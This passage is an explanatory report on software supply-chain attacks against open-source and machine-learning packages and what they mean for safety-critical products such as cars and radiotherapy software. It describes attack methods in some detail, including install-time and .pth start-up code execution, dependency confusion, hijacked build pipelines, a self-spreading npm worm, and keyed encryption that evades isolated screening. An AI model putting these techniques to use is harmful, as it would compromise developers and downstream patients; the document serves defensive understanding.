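# Supply-chain attacks on open-source and machine-learning software in safety-critical systems

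## What is a software supply-chain attack, and where can one touch a life-critical system?

A software supply-chain attack is the deliberate alteration of a software component, development tool or distribution channel to harm its downstream users. The attacker changes something the victim already trusts and waits for the victim to install it, without having to break into the victim's computers. The idea is about fifty years old. In 1972 the United States Air Force began a security review of Multics, an operating system sold by Honeywell. The reviewers' 1974 report described how someone might hide a "trap door" in an ordinary system call, so that on one very unlikely input the call would let its user read or write any word of the system's core memory. Cox (2025), in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, retells the episode and argues that the basic problem has not changed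 since.

Software now contains much more borrowed code than it once did. *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models to Analyze Software Supply* (Singla, Anandayuvaraj and colleagues, 2023) cites an industry survey in which open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and reuse, made up about 80% of the average product's code. Makers of cars, medical devices, aircraft and factory machinery also use open-source code, and an attacker who alters one popular component can in principle reach every product that includes it.

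The software supply chain is everything outside a product's own code that shapes the finished software, including people. It includes dependencies, which are pieces of software that another piece needs in order to work. Dependencies have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, so a developer who asks for one package may receive forty, most of them from people the developer doesn't know. Developers usually fetch packages from a registry, a public download service such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A project's maintainer has the right to change it and release new versions, and may be a company's employee or an unpaid volunteer. A build pipeline is the automated system that compiles the code, tests it and publishes the result.

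A software supply chain is larger than most developers assume. Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, counted what goes into kubelet, a program that manages individual machines in a data centre. Building it takes 3,289 commands and uses 1,581 packages from 137 separately released modules, and he calls it a fairly small program. He adds that the supply chain also includes every computer and service the software passes through on its way to the user, because someone could alter it at any of them.

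Singla and colleagues quote counts by the software company Sonatype of 216 recorded supply-chain attacks between February 2015 and June 2019, and 88,000 in its report for 2022. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) cites a more recent Sonatype total of over 1.2 million malicious packages across four registries. The growth in these numbers is a poor guide to the growth in damage, because the counts switch from attacks to packages, and a malicious package does no harm if nobody installs it. Some attacks were clearly targeted. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) describes an attack on PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, in which the attackers replaced one of its dependencies with a malicious package without changing PyTorch's own source code.

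### Planted code and honest mistakes

A dangerous component can result from a mistake rather than an attack. In 2021 researchers discovered that Log4j, a Java library that programs use to write their logs, would fetch and run code from any web address if it logged text in a certain format. In Minecraft, a chat message was enough to take over the server. Cox classes this mistake as a vulnerability, an accidental weakness that someone can exploit. He contrasts it with event-stream, an npm package in which researchers found disguised code in 2018. That code was an attack because somebody wrote it to steal bitcoin wallets, which it did only when a developer had built the package into one mobile app, Copay.

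The two may end the same way for the victim, but an engineer who has to show that a product is fit for use needs different evidence for each.

Once someone reports a vulnerability, public databases list the package and the affected versions, and a scanner can compare those entries with the list of components in a product. Before it is reported, tests still have a fair chance of finding it, because nobody designed it to evade them. Developers can also search for vulnerabilities by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs until it malfunctions. When a vulnerability is found, they still have to establish whether the product ever runs the faulty code and whether an outsider can send the input that triggers it.

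To keep planted code hidden, an attacker can read an open-source project's tests and choose a trigger (the input, date or condition that activates the code) that no test contains. No database lists the alteration until somebody notices it. A clean scan and a long record of passed tests are therefore weak evidence against an attack, even when they are good evidence against mistakes. It is more useful to examine the component's history, including who released this version, whether the file in the registry matches the public source code, which machine built it, and who had access to that machine.

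Attacks can be hard to tell from accidents, because an attacker may plant something that looks like a mistake. In a study by Singla and colleagues, pairs of analysts read reports on 69 supply-chain failures from 1984 to 2022, drawn from a catalogue kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body. Among other things, they judged whether each cause was accidental or deliberate. Their agreement on this was high, at 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Their agreement on the kind of harm that resulted was only 0.34. So intent is usually clear in the cases that people have written up. The score doesn't account for attacks successfully disguised as mistakes, because the catalogue would list them as accidents or omit them.

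### Systems that can injure people

*What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026) defines safety-critical software as software whose malfunction can cause injury, loss of life or environmental harm. A safety function is the part of a safety-critical system that prevents or limits a particular hazard, such as the interlock that cuts a radiotherapy machine's beam when the treatment-room door opens.

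Each industry has a standard that classifies software by how much harm its failure could do and requires more evidence at each higher level. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, runs from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D, with a category below them, QM, for software that has no safety role. IEC 62304, for medical devices, has classes A to C. Because evidence is expensive, engineers try to confine the most dangerous logic to as little code as possible and keep the rest at lower levels.

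That habit largely decides where outside code ends up. LeVasseur reports interviews with engineers who use Rust, a programming language with its own public registry of packages. An architect at a carmaker said that at the lowest level of criticality his team could use any package from the registry, provided they prepared it for production. At higher levels, teams rewrote outside packages, wrapped them so they could replace them later, or did without. An aerospace engineer described a culture in which "we must own all the code ourselves". The Rust project chose whom to interview, so these accounts may not be representative, but they suggest that the parts of a product most open to a poisoned package are usually not the parts that can kill someone directly. The examples below complicate that picture, because open-source software has been moving into more critical systems.

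### In the product, in the workshop and in the surroundings

Outside software can affect a life-critical system through the code shipped in the product, the tools used to build or test it, and the surrounding systems it needs to operate.

Cars are the clearest case of shipped code. In May 2025 Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, announced that the certification firm exida had certified its Linux-based operating system for vehicles to ASIL B. Red Hat lists driver-assistance systems among the intended uses, and Nissan is developing its next vehicle platform on the system. A product derived from ROS 2, an open-source framework through which a robot's sensors, planning software and motors exchange messages, has reached a higher level. In a statement published by the Open Source Robotics Alliance, the company Apex.AI describes its product Apex.Grace as a modified copy of ROS 2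 certified to ASIL D. The ordinary version of ROS 2 is also in use. Companies have listed orchard machines, warehouse vehicles and an airport luggage handler in the project's directory of users. All are heavy enough to hurt a bystander, though the entries do not show whether any safety function relies on ROS 2. Zephyr, a small open-source operating system for embedded devices, is at an earlier stage. According to TFiR, a technology news site, the certifying authority has approved the project's concept for meeting IEC 61508, a step that comes before certification of the finished software.

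Medicine has adopted trained models as well as code. MONAI is an open-source framework for medical imaging, built on PyTorch. Its maintainers report more than 9.5 million installations from PyPI and offer over 40 trained models, each a bundle of weights (the numbers a model has learned), configuration and the code that runs it. Mayo Clinic in Florida runs models packaged this way inside its clinical radiology system. Siemens Healthineers has adopted MONAI's deployment module for two imaging platforms. Niewolny's *Siemens Healthineers Adopts MONAI Deploy for Medical Imaging AI* reports that these platforms have more than 15,000 installations between them. That figure counts installations of the platforms, not hospitals that use a MONAI model.

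Development tools are not shipped with a product, but they can alter it. A compiler turns source code into the instructions a machine runs, so a compiler that has been tampered with can compromise a product even if its source code is clean. In 2015, as Cox recounts, researchers found that attackers had posted an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, on Chinese file-sharing sites, where many developers went for a faster download. The altered copy added malicious code to every iPhone app it built, and at least two widely used apps carried that code to their users. Xcode is not open source and those apps were not safety-critical, but the same method could work with open-source tools and safety-critical software.

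Developers of safety-critical systems now use open-source compilers. Ferrous Systems distributes one for Rust, called Ferrocene, which the inspection company TÜV SÜD has qualified for work up to ASIL D, SIL 3 and medical Class C. It is a separate question whether qualification would expose a deliberately planted change rather than an accidental bug. A firmware engineer who builds mobile robots to SIL 2 told LeVasseur that Rust's compiler does roughly 90% of the checking his team used to need other tools for. This improves quality, but it also means that the same program both produces the code and checks it.

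The systems around a life-critical product are the easiest to overlook because people don't think of them as part of it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The Royal Surrey Hospital in England had to cancel its scheduled radiotherapy that day. *Royal Surrey Hospital declares critical incident over global IT outage* (McGachy, 2024) reproduces the hospital's statement that the outage had affected Varian, the IT system it uses to deliver the treatment. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, probed American hospitals' internet addresses from outside and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. They could not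 confirm with each hospital what clinicians had lost.

CrowdStrike's update was a mistake in commercial software, but it is good evidence of the path an attack could take. A component that no device maker had chosen, running on computers near the device, was enough to stop treatment. Attackers have deliberately caused similar disruption with ransomware. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* reports that ransomware in the French town of Dax wiped out the digital record of which instruments were sterile, and the hospital cancelled operations. In all these cases, the harm came from systems or data being unavailable. Altering a treatment without anyone noticing is different, and would generally require compromising the product itself or its tools.

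### A scan of three driving systems

Commercial makers rarely publish how much outside software their safety-critical products contain or what condition it is in, but some driving software is open to inspection. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) examines Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu; Autoware, which builds on ROS; and comma.ai's openpilot, which does lane keeping and adaptive cruise control under a driver's supervision.

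They used static analysis, in which a tool reads code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate problems. Flawfinder scanned the C and C++ files, Bandit scanned the Python files, and Semgrep scanned both and checked third-party libraries. As a second check on the libraries, they used Microsoft's sbom-tool to list each project's components and a scanner called Grype to compare those lists with databases of known vulnerabilities.

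| Project | Semgrep: findings in own code | Semgrep: findings in third-party libraries | Semgrep: dependencies scanned | Grype: known vulnerabilities in components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 71 | 91 | 1,515 | 84 (among 1,532 components) |
| openpilot | 57 | 1 | 314 | 3 |
| Autoware Core | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two library checks on Apollo gave similar results, which lends some weight to the figure. Autoware's zero is much weaker evidence. Haque and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a smaller codebase or up-to-date dependencies, but Semgrep found no component list for that project and scanned none of its dependencies, so it would have reported zero whether or not they had flaws.

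Not all of Apollo's 91 findings are ways to crash a car. Semgrep marked some of the packages as unreachable, meaning they are in the repository but the program never calls them. The critical and high-severity examples that Haque and colleagues list, such as ejs, json5 and loader-utils, are JavaScript packages from npm, whereas Apollo's perception, planning and control code is mainly C++ and Python. Counts of weaknesses in a project's own code also vary widely by tool. Flawfinder reported 604 in Apollo's C and C++ files, while Semgrep found 71 in the whole project. One table lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot out of 481 analysed, which makes sense only if the first number counts warnings rather than files. Haque and colleagues say their results may include false alarms and misses.

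A static-analysis finding is a reason to investigate, not a proven exploit or an attack. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone planted malicious code in these projects, though tools that search for familiar mistakes would probably miss it if someone had. The study's most reliable figure is that a single driving system uses about 1,500 pieces of third-party software.

### What a contouring tool trusts

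Suppose a small company sells a program that automates contouring, the job of outlining a tumour and the healthy organs around it on a patient's CT scan before radiotherapy. Planning software then uses the outlines to work out how to aim the beams so that the dose falls inside the tumour's outline and spares the organs. The company writes the program in Python, downloads a pre-trained model to draw the outlines, and ships everything on a Linux base. Such models already exist. VISTA-3D, available through MONAI, outlines more than 120 kinds of anatomical structure on CT scans.

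If the outline of the spinal cord is a centimetre out, the plan may put dose into the cord. The main protection is a clinician who checks each contour before treatment, and that check works better against a wild error than against a small, plausible one. To get the outline right, the company and the hospital rely on:

- the Python packages that read scans, handle arrays and run the model, with all their transitive dependencies and every maintainer who can release a new version;
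- PyPI, to deliver the files that those maintainers uploaded;
- the downloaded model, which means its weights, the code bundled with it, the site that hosts it, and whoever trained it on whatever scans they had;
- the Linux distribution, and the volunteers and companies who package its several hundred components;
- the company's compilers, test tools and build pipeline, including any outside scripts that run there;
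- the hospital's network, its planning system, and the security software on the computers that connect them.

The company wrote almost none of this. It could not name most of the people involved.

### Adding up small risks

Suppose the contouring tool has 1,500 dependencies, about as many as Apollo, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a given year. Nobody has measured that rate; it is an assumption, chosen to look reassuringly small. If the dependencies are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean for a year is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 1,500 times, or about 0.985. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

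1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1500 ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5% a year. LeVasseur mentions products with lifetimes of 15 to 20 years. Over 15 years the same assumptions give about 20%. (A compromised dependency is not yet a harmed patient. The company must also take in the bad version, and the planted code must do something that matters there.)

The result is almost proportional to the guessed probability. At 1 in a million the yearly figure is 0.15%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 14%. The bigger problem is the assumption of independence, which fails for several reasons. One maintainer may control dozens of packages, so one stolen password can give an attacker access to all of them. Many projects share a registry or a build service. Attackers also prefer packages that thousands of others depend on, so the risk is uneven across the list.

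Shared control makes compromises rarer, but each one affects many packages at once. Kubelet's 1,581 packages would carry a yearly risk of about 1.6% if each could be compromised independently. But they come from only 137 modules, and if whole modules are compromised instead, with the same odds for each, the risk drops to 0.14%. The CrowdStrike outage similarly caused many failures at once. In the two weeks before it, Tully and colleagues recorded an average of 6 outages a day in the interfaces through which hospitals' record systems exchange data. On 19 July they recorded 128, a number that independent failures at the earlier rate would essentially never produce.

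The second effect is harder for safety engineers to handle, because they often guard against failure by duplication. Suppose the hospital runs a second contouring program from another vendor and compares the two outlines. If each program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a year, and the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. But if both vendors use the same package to read the scans, an attacker who controls that package can make both programs produce the same wrong outline. The comparison will then show no difference, and the chance that both are compromised is back to 1 in 100,000.

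## How do attackers get malicious code into packages that others install?

An attacker's goal is to place malicious code in an open-source component so that it runs on users' computers. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) collects the known ways of doing this from 183 scientific papers and from blog posts and incident reports. It arranges them as an attack tree with that goal at the top. Each branch is one way of reaching the goal above it, and the attacker needs only one branch to work.

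The tree contains 107 attack vectors, backed by 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities, and Ladisa and colleagues match it to 33 safeguards. Its main branches differ in how much the attacker interferes with other people's projects. Attackers who write and advertise a new malicious package don't interfere with them, and those who give a package a name that people will confuse with a legitimate one interfere very little. The largest branch covers subverting a legitimate package, and it is large because a project has so many people and machines to attack. Attackers can change the package's source code, tamper with its build or replace the version that users download.

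The tree includes a kind of attack similar to what happened in 2026. An attacker can take over a maintainer's computer through another malicious component that the maintainer installed, such as a code editor plugin. Ladisa and colleagues draw this as a link back to the top of the tree, so a successful attack on one project can be used to start an attack on the next.

In a late 2021 survey of 134 developers, about 90% had heard of packages that are malicious from the start, but only 64% knew that an attacker could insert code while a legitimate package was being built. For every type of attack but one, most of the developers didn't know whether they had any protection.

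### Installing a package can run its code

It is natural to think of a downloaded package as inert until a program uses it. Often it isn't.

npm has long let a package include scripts that run during installation. Honest packages use them to compile parts of themselves for the user's machine. Python packages that arrive as source code can do much the same, because pip, Python's installer, runs the package's own build script. Most Python packages now arrive ready-built, in a format called a wheel, which has no installation script. But a wheel can still add a file ending in .pth to the folder where Python keeps its packages.

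Python reads these .pth files every time it starts. They mainly list extra folders where Python should look for code, but if a line begins with the word "import", Python executes it. An attacker who gets a .pth file onto a computer can therefore run code there whenever anyone starts Python. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that this is a well-documented feature. Python also loads a file called sitecustomize.py at start-up if it finds one.

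Planted code can also stay inactive until a program imports the package. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, examined malicious packages called aiohttp-ssl and aiohttp-openssl, named after aiohttp, a popular Python library for web connections. They contained an archive named server.crt to look like a security certificate. An inconspicuous line elsewhere in the package loaded a module from the archive, and loading it ran the malicious code.

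For the company with the contouring program, this means a package can do harm without being part of the product. A developer who installs a package to try it out and deletes it an hour later may already have run the attacker's code.

### Names that look right

Confusing names take little effort to exploit because the attacker relies on a person choosing the wrong package and doesn't have to break into anyone's account. Ladisa and colleagues distinguish seven kinds, including typing errors (dajngo for django), added or changed hyphens (setup-tools for setuptools), plausible endings such as "dev", and company names used to suggest an official product.

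In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one. Companies often combine public packages with private ones that they keep on an internal server. The security researcher Alex Birsan noticed that some companies had let the names of their private packages become public, for instance in files on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nobody had registered those names on the public registries, so he registered them himself. When a company's installer searched for the private package, it now found two packages with the same name. In some configurations it installed whichever had the higher version number, so Birsan gave his a very high one.

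His packages sent him the computer's name, the username and the current folder, which proved that his code had run. By February 2021, when he published the results, it had run inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, all of which had agreed to outside security testing. The organisations' tools had fetched his packages even though their developers had typed the correct names.

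In December 2022, an attacker used the same weakness to steal data from PyTorch users. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are automatic daily snapshots of the newest code, needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker uploaded a malicious package under it, and pip gave the PyPI copy precedence. From 25 to 30 December, anyone who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux received the malicious package. It copied SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder.

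The damage was limited because PyTorch's stable releases did not use the package, and the malicious code ran only if a program imported it, which PyTorch did not do by default. The maintainers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack.

### A project handed to a stranger

An attacker who takes control of an existing project gets all its users at once. One attacker asked for control of the npm package event-stream, was given it, and used the package to steal from Copay's bitcoin wallets.

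Dominic Tarr wrote the event-stream package to handle streams of data. By 2018 he hadn't used it for years, but it still had well over a million downloads a week. That year someone with the username right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr, who earned nothing from the project, handed over the publishing rights. In September the new maintainer released a version with an added dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at first. In early October a new version of flatmap-stream contained encrypted code, and event-stream's users began to receive it automatically.

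The decryption key was the description in Copay's package file, so decryption failed in every other project. When Copay's developers built their app, the code decrypted itself and added instructions for stealing the contents of large wallets. By then right9ctrl had released a new major version of event-stream without the bad dependency, so a developer who inspected the latest version would have found nothing wrong. Developers exposed the attack in November after noticing a routine warning, which appeared because the malicious code called an encryption function that Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, was about to retire.

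The attacker didn't need to break into anything, and Tarr's decision was an ordinary one for a volunteer with an old project. The person who later planted a backdoor in XZ Utils also became a maintainer first, but spent more than two years on the effort.

### Hijacked build pipelines

An attacker can interfere with the build pipeline instead of targeting people. Ladisa and colleagues note that this reaches fewer users than changing the source, because it doesn't affect anyone who builds the software themselves. But malicious code is harder to find in a finished package, particularly a compiled one.

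Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python package for detecting objects in images and video. Like many GitHub projects, it ran scripts automatically whenever an outsider proposed a change. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a change from a branch (a named working copy of the code) whose name contained commands. One of the scripts inserted the name into a command line, which caused the commands to run. The attacker used the resulting access to add a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers to the project's next releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which reached PyPI through the official publishing process.

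The source code on GitHub contained no such program, so reading it would not have helped. The maintainers withdrew both releases. Within days the attacker published two more, this time straight to PyPI with an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. (A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password.)

Mining is conspicuous because it keeps the processor busy. Users would probably have taken much longer to notice a quieter attack.

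### A worm in npm

In September 2025 an attacker automated the whole process with a worm that researchers named Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected npm package, an installation script searched the computer for passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it used the token to release infected versions of that developer's own packages, which spread the worm to other developers who installed them. The worm also posted the stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories. It infected more than 500 packages.

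Whether a worm like this grows or dies out depends on how many new maintainers each infected maintainer passes it to. For example, at a hypothetical average of 1.5, one infection leads to about 58 new infections in the tenth round, while at 0.5 the worm soon disappears. Popular packages and publishing tokens that stay valid for months both raise the average.

A second wave in November 2025 ran its script earlier in the installation and tried to delete the user's home folder if it could neither steal anything nor spread. On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido found a related campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, an open-source project that checked whether it was affected, the campaign had published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and 2 PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was the official package of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. *Mini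 Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, an unofficial write-up, describes later offshoots that used .pth files in PyPI packages and reached established packages used by researchers.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call language models from many companies. It can run as a library inside another program or as a "proxy", a central server through which an organisation sends all its requests. The proxy stores keys to the organisation's accounts with those companies, which makes it attractive to attackers, who compromised LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026.

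The March attack apparently began with another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers run in their build pipelines to look for vulnerabilities. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy on 19 March. The group released a malicious version, 0.69.4, and redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. Projects that specified an older, trusted version by its label could therefore receive the attackers' code.

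LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy, a scanner, without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, report that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing releases as permanent, unencrypted settings. Any program that ran there could read them, including Trivy, which had no need to publish anything. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised Trivy read the credentials and that the attackers used them.

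At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they seem to have bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded both versions directly. The first version hid its malicious code in the proxy. The second also had a .pth file, which made the malicious code run whenever Python started. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what they found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

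The malicious .pth file exposed the attack by freezing a laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) is by an engineer who set out to find the cause. The file started another copy of Python, which read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of resources. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) adds that the attackers then flooded the public warning on GitHub with automated comments and used a stolen maintainer account to close it.

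The evidence that the attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy is incomplete. BoostSecurity inspected logs from LiteLLM's pipeline for 19 to 24 March, and every run it sampled had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. A run outside the sample may have installed the malicious version, or the attackers may have obtained the credentials elsewhere. Dholakia and Jaff's account of the weaknesses in their own pipeline remains valid in either case.

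Sources also disagree about how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM says it lasted about 40 minutes, which would mean it ended at roughly 11:20, but Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 and PyPI's quarantine at 13:38. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check. According to SOCRadar (2026), an analysis published in August found that the exposure began before the PyPI releases.

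Many victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning experiments, among the packages that could bring it in as a transitive dependency. In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A domain's appearance in the archive doesn't prove that anyone broke into that company, but it does mean the stolen data had spread beyond the original thieves.

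### Signed by the right pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists some of the changes: the project ran releases from a private repository, signed its ready-to-run server images, and let only an account tied to one laptop in the office approve publication. On 21 October an attacker released a malicious version through this process.

The chain began with a mistake nearly five months earlier. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, set it out in LiteLLM's own final account:

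1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system that ran coding agents. Colleagues noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. They never cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the system, and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The token had the owner's full powers, and GitHub did not ask for a second factor when someone used it.
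3. The attacker ran scripts in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more secrets, among them the tokens of two engineers who had maintainers' rights.
4. The attacker then proposed a change that would make the release pipeline fetch its code from a different repository. The approval rules blocked it, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.
5. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

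The substitute repository belonged to "Berri-AI", a lookalike of LiteLLM's real owner on GitHub, "BerriAI". This time the attacker used a lookalike name to deceive people who might read the build records.

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The poisoned server images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Some were labeled "latest", which many users download without specifying a version. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, reports that the package added three files that ran whenever Python started. It says nobody has established a link to the March attackers.

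The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the poisoned version was downloaded about 49,000 times in a hundred minutes. Help Net Security puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or some 230,000 per hundred minutes. If both figures are right, downloads of the poisoned version were only about a fifth of the usual total. Many other installs were probably protected because they specified an older version, though traffic also varies with the time of day. Downloads include automated copies, so the number of victims is smaller than the number of downloads.

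In March, the attackers bypassed the official build pipeline, so comparing the package with the project's build records could have exposed the attack. In October, the pipeline itself built and signed the malicious release. The signature was genuine and correctly showed who had built the package, but it gave no protection against someone who could control what the pipeline built.

Early reports described a different leak, of tokens in log files, because LiteLLM suspected this on the first day. Jensen and Wang's account replaces that explanation.

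### An unexplained case at Microsoft

On 17 November 2026 an attacker released two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) summarises analyses of the attack by three security companies. After PyPI quarantined the first version, 1.26.1, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, so the quarantine had not removed the attacker's publishing rights. None of the three companies explains how the attacker got those rights.

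Both versions relied on the genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally while a .pth file ran the malicious code in the background. The code copied stored secrets, read the settings of up to 300 other running programs, and requested new access tokens from cloud services. Projects often give build servers permission to request these tokens because short-lived tokens are safer than permanent ones, but malicious code on the server can use the same permission. StepSecurity, one of the three companies, found no confirmation that any service had issued a token to the malicious code.

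### Harmless when tested alone

A cautious company may install each new package on an isolated computer, watch what it does and approve it if nothing suspicious happens. On 2 December 2026, the security company Island described a PyPI campaign designed to get past this check.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker used a technique Island calls DevGating in eight packages, published in four waves starting on 25 September. The packages were working utilities, including one that reads email messages. In each wave, the attacker split the malicious code between two packages from separate accounts. The attacker also encrypted the code, using as the key the name of a module that a real project would usually have loaded already. On a test machine that loaded only the suspect package, that module was missing, so the code stayed encrypted.

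Both ideas had precedents. Endor Labs' *Divide and hide* describes an earlier pair of PyPI packages, ttlo and gisi, that split the code for hijacking Instagram accounts between them. The event-stream attacker had also taken a key from the surrounding project, but that key worked only in Copay, while a common module name works in many projects.

If the contouring company screens packages this way and an attacker chooses PyTorch's name as the key, the malicious code stays inactive during screening, where PyTorch is absent, but runs in the product, where PyTorch is always loaded. Island recommends testing with common libraries already in place. That would catch this version of the attack, but an attacker could choose a less common module, and the tester can't load them all.

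DevGating has done little known damage. Each package had at most a few hundred downloads by mid-November, and Island doesn't know whether the latest pair ever ran in a real project. DevGating's current payload is a harmless placeholder, although an earlier wave installed a program that gave the attacker remote control. The start-up file it plants stays behind when the user uninstalls the package, and the attacker can change what that file fetches at any time.

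### Why thieves want credentials

The Ultralytics attacker wanted processing power, and the event-stream attacker wanted bitcoin. Code meant to interfere with machinery is rarer than code written for either of these purposes. One example is Sharp7Extend, a package aimed at industrial controllers. Most of the other payloads collected credentials.

The thieves' immediate motive seems to be money. Help Net Security reports that Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys for access to AI models about four and a half hours after the October theft. Criminals use such keys to run expensive models on someone else's account. Jensen and Wang also found that the intruder in LiteLLM's systems looked mainly for keys to AI services. None of these reports describes a thief using stolen credentials to alter a physical product.

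A build server at the contouring company might hold a token that can change the source code, a key to the cloud storage that holds the model's weights, and the means to sign updates so that hospitals' computers accept them. An attacker with all three could change where the software outlines a spinal cord without altering any of its 1,500 dependencies.

The theft could start with a package that is not in the product. Some of the engineers LeVasseur interviewed keep outside code away from their most critical functions. This limits what a poisoned library can do inside the device, but it doesn't protect the computers on which they write and build those functions. If Trivy was the source of the March attack, LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials through a security tool that it ran but did not ship with its software.

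Stolen credentials can also remain usable for months. LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after it became public. A company that discovers such a theft has to cancel every credential the thief could have reached and then find out whether anyone used one in the meantime. In March, LiteLLM compared 20 of its earlier PyPI releases with the source code they were supposed to come from, and all matched. A device maker would have to do the same for software already running in hospitals, and decide whether clinicians should keep using it during the check.

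## How did the XZ Utils backdoor pass review, testing and release?

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In February 2024 a maintainer using the name Jia Tan, which was almost certainly false, released a version with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers without logging in. Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years. Five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, traced slow logins to the new version and published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). By then the backdoor had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but there is no sign that anyone used it.

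### Why a login service loaded a compression library

Lasse Collin started XZ Utils in 2005 and maintained it without pay. Its library, liblzma, became part of the package installers that Linux distributions depend on, and the kernel can use the same compression for its start-up files.

The attacker's target was OpenSSH, the usual software for logging in to a Linux machine remotely. Its server program, sshd, waits for connections and checks who is connecting. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and stops services, once sshd was ready. The modification used a systemd library that depended on liblzma, so sshd on those systems loaded liblzma into its own memory whenever it started.

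Cox points out that OpenSSH's developers were careful to avoid unnecessary dependencies, and that Debian undid some of that work. Weeks before the attack, systemd's developers were discussing whether to drop compression libraries such as liblzma. Cox speculates that the discussion may have hurried the attacker.

### Two years of useful work

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attack from 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the project), 307 mailing-list messages and the project's activity on GitHub. The Jia Tan account's first proposal, on 29 October 2021, was a settings file for text editors. Competent code reviews followed. Over the next two years, most of the account's contributions were documentation and translations, which need little knowledge of the code and attract little scrutiny. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024.

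Collin came under pressure in the spring of 2022. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone called Jigar Kumar appeared on the mailing list and complained about slow releases. Another newcomer, Dennis Ens, joined in. *Closing the Chain* (2025) treats both as suspected sock puppets, which are false identities run by someone already in the conversation. Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan "will have a bigger role in the future".

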